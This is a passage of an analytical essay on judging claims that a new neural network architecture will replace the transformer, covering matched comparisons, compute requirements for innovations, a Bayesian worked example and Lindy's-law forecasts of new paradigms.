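| Spiking chips | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Models of the cortex | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Capsules | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Neuro-symbolic hybrids | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Transformer | Partly | Only by 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear-attention hybrids | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
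| Representation-predicting world models | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Small recursive models | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

The best sign for telling the successes from the failures is a lead that lasts as compute increases, but it is also the hardest to see early. Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle showed such a lead in chess by about 1980. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" reported results for two main sizes of transformer, only about sevenfold apart in training compute. The first good comparison with LSTMs over a wide range came three years later.

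Even this sign has a counterexample. xLSTM beat the transformer over a wide range of budgets in its developers' own tests, but it has not become the standard design. Loss curves don't measure how hard it is to switch architectures.

Designs with a lot of built-in structure often start ahead and then lose their lead. For example, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares how closely different networks resemble the brain's visual system. CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network inspired by biology, scored well after very little training, while vision transformers lagged. With more training, the gap narrowed, and vision transformers could overtake CORnet-S. Resemblance to the brain differs from skill at a task, but image classifiers followed the same pattern.

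Matched comparisons are easier for an outsider to check, and a proper one would have exposed the weak baselines behind the early capsule results. But they are also easy to get wrong. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual rule for updating a network's parameters. Inventors had claimed that such alternatives made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. But changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, and about 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. One of them was Muon, which earlier papers had claimed doubled training speed.

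These are training methods, but the same problem affects architectures. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* why small baselines are so often bad. They trained language models with many randomly chosen settings and counted how many came close to the best loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance (1 − 0.921^4) of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

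Lourie and colleagues could not see a scaling law when they tried only 4 settings per model size, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 256 they got an accurate one. Their smallest models trained in under an hour on one GPU, which puts such a search within reach of many university groups. They also used the approach to study where a transformer's normalisation layers should go, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that putting the layers before each operation works better as models grow. Small tests can therefore be informative if the testers put equal effort into both designs. Extrapolating from them is still risky, because small errors in the fitted curve compound.

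The result of a test can also depend on when it ends. Wen and colleagues found that two methods could swap rank late in training, as the learning rate falls. Wang and colleagues saw similar reversals and compared designs only at the end of each training stage.

The other signs are useful mainly for ruling things out:

- **Hardware:** Expert systems ran on ordinary computers and faded anyway. Convolutional networks suited the processors of the 1980s badly and won once GPUs arrived. A poor fit is a reason to expect delay, which matters a great deal in a five-year forecast and less in a 30-year one.
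- **Replication:** Many companies built profitable expert systems, which showed only that the method worked in narrow subjects.
- **Breadth:** The transformer handled translation and grammar in its first paper, and other groups soon used it for much more. Deep search won at chess without being any use for language, so a narrow design can still succeed in its own field.
- **Hand-entered knowledge:** Deep Blue had about 8,000 hand-chosen features and beat Kasparov. Numenta's method had very little built-in knowledge of its tasks and never caught on.

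Linear-attention hybrids have nearly all six signs, yet the best matched estimate of their gain in training is only about 1.16-fold. The signs help a forecaster judge whether a gain is real, but the forecaster also has to estimate its size.

An accurate criticism of existing systems does not separate the successes from the failures, though people often treat it as a seventh sign. Hinton was right that convolutional networks struggled with unusual viewpoints, and Mead was right that chips wasted energy moving data. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* uses the same kind of argument to support Sam Altman's bet on a successor to the transformer, citing recent proofs that some of the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that better data and more compute cannot remove. Those proofs are a good reason to look for alternatives, but they do not show which alternative will work.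 For example, a fixed-size memory avoids the growing computation that attention requires on longer text, but it loses details such as phone numbers.

### Famous failures and forgotten successes

The cases in these tables can't be used to calculate a success rate, because most of them were chosen for being famous. People still argue about Cyc, but few outside the field have heard of RMSNorm, a simplified way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range.

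*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations from the technical reports for two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight are changes to architecture, including the transformer, RMSNorm and a new way of marking word positions. Counting ideas like these suggests that architecture research succeeds quite often, while counting famous failures suggests that it almost never does. But only one of the eight, the transformer, became the new default, and the other seven improved it, which is what matters for judging a claim that another design will become the default.

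Funding also affects the record. In Wang and colleagues' survey of papers on language-model architecture, academic work made up about a third of the papers but received less than 10% of the citations. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and that company researchers specialised in data- and compute-heavy methods. Universities produced 7 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list, and only one of those, RMSNorm, was a change to architecture.

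Companies may have better ideas. They may also be the only ones who can afford to show that an idea works at scale, which then brings citations. The lack of a large test is therefore weak evidence against a design from a university group with a few GPUs, but much stronger evidence if the design came from a company that has been able to afford such a test for years, although a company may also keep a good result secret.

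### How much compute a new idea needs

For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. The transformer paper's experiments used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight GPUs. Those for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a 2024 method that compresses the keys and values a transformer stores, used nearly 4,000 times as much. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 4.1-fold for the compute used in notable training runs.

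Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors could show that the answer was unchanged without training a whole model. Some of them still needed many chips at once.

Barnett studied whether legal limits on compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms. About half of the innovations Barnett examined would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100 GPUs. Having little compute therefore does not rule out an important discovery.

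The study is less reassuring about whether researchers would recognise a breakthrough. It covers only ideas that succeeded, and omits failed experiments and most of the later work that showed the ideas held up in large models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if a breakthrough's advantage appears only in larger tests, a shortage of compute could also stop researchers from noticing that they had already made it.

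In Barnett's list, the four architectural changes from 2017 to 2021 each used fewer than 10^21 operations, while the four from 2023 and 2024 each used more. Good ideas may now take more compute to find, or richer laboratories may have run bigger experiments because they could.

### A worked example

Suppose someone claims that a new design will be the default at the leading AI companies within five years. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

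If the chance that anything replaces the transformer within five years is, say, 30%, each of ten equally promising designs starts at 3%. With 30 such designs, each starts at 1%. The 30% may be too high. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading in January 2027, about 14 months later. If the risk of losing the lead stayed at 2% every 14 months, it would be only about 8% over five years.

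New evidence then changes the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the design will succeed) ÷ P(evidence if it will not)

An outside team runs a matched comparison at one compute budget, and the new design wins. If 80% of future defaults would pass this test and 40% of other designs would, the result multiplies the odds that the design will become a default by 80 ÷ 40 = 2. A second team, with its own code and data, then finds that the lead grows over a thousandfold range of compute. If 40% of future defaults would show this and 5% of other designs would, the finding multiplies the odds by 8.

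A probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. Multiplying by 2 and by 8 gives odds of 0.495, which is a probability of about 33% (0.495 ÷ 1.495).

| Starting probability | After the first result | After both, if independent | After both, if they share a weak baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 33% | 11% |
| 1% | 2% | 14% | 4% |

Even with strong evidence in its favor, the design is more likely to fail than to succeed. This estimate depends heavily on the starting probability, which is little more than a guess, so a forecaster should try several.

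Multiplying the factors is correct only if the two results are independent once we know whether the design will succeed. In particular, a doomed design that passes the first test must be no more likely than other doomed designs to pass the second. This condition fails if both teams compare the design with the same badly tuned transformer, because a design that beat a weak baseline once will probably do so again. Suppose the shared baseline raises a doomed design's chance of passing the second test from 5% to 20%. The second factor then falls from 8 to 2, and the 3% prior rises to only 11%.

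Capsules' early wins on overlapping digits and distorted digits both depended on weak baselines, so they were not two separate successes.

An inventor's own favourable comparison should barely change the estimated odds that a design will succeed, because almost every new design is announced with one. If all successful designs and 95% of failures come with such a result, it multiplies the odds of success by about 1.05.

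### Would a new paradigm take a long time?

Each candidate is unlikely to replace the transformer, but something still might. This matters for the common argument that language models cannot reach general AI, so it needs a new paradigm, so it must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument and disputes the third.

He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. His figures fit a simple formula. If the current paradigm has lasted T years, the chance that a comparable advance arrives within the next x years is

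x / (T + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which raises those times to 16 years and about five years. People who think language models are enough for general AI expect it at about the same time as the 25% dates. Counting from the transformer, the chance of such an advance within five years is 5/14, or 36%, far above the 8% implied by the Metaculus figure.

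The weakest part of the argument is the rule, which bases a forecast on a single interval. On Alexander's list, the landmark before deep learning is the multi-layer perceptron of 1967. In 2009, just before the date he chooses for deep learning, the formula would have given a new breakthrough a 2% chance of arriving within a year. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given even odds of another advance on that scale by 2019. His list also omits the development of backpropagation, which would change the intervals. The 25% is a useful warning against saying "almost zero", but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

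General AI might also need more than one such advance. Alexander's estimate covers the arrival of the next big idea, which may not be the missing one.

Another objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Alexander replies that the number of researchers usually grows enough to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI systems will speed up the search. Both claims are plausible, but they are guesses about a field that has had very few advances of this size.

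The delay between invention and use is harder to dismiss. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and that a new design could use the computers companies already have. That would help a design that runs well on GPUs, but the design would still need tuning and testing, which took MiniMax thousands of experiments for a less radical change.

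In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes guesses that the delay could be much shorter. He thinks a future paradigm might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. He accepts that this is wildly different from what happened with language models, and it also differs from every other case here. These cases can't disprove his guess, because it is about a kind of algorithm nobody has built, but they give no reason to expect such a short path.

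Alexander goes further, arguing that the best forecast is still to extrapolate from the scaling of current models. If scaling stalls, he expects companies to spend a few months trying ideas they already have, find one that works and carry on. Speech recognition partly supports him, because researchers already knew about neural networks when the older systems seemed to be reaching their limit. But that field had struggled for years. Companies now have far more money and computing power, so the next delay could well be shorter, though "a few months" is still optimistic.

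Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm is a poor reason to be confident that general AI is decades away, but he has not shown that the current trend gives the right date if a new paradigm is needed.

### Questions to ask about the next claim

1. What would success mean? Becoming the default is much rarer than becoming a component, and no design has yet made large budgets unnecessary.
2. How many settings did the testers try for the old design, and how many for the new one?
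3. At how many compute budgets did they compare finished models, and did the gain grow, stay flat or shrink?
4. Who has repeated the result, and did they use their own baseline, code and data?
5. Does the gain appear on tasks the inventors did not choose?
6. Does the design run fast on chips that companies already own? If not, how many years would new software or hardware take?
7. How much better will the rival be by the time this design is ready?
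8. If nobody has run a large test, is that because nobody could afford one, or because those who could have lost interest?
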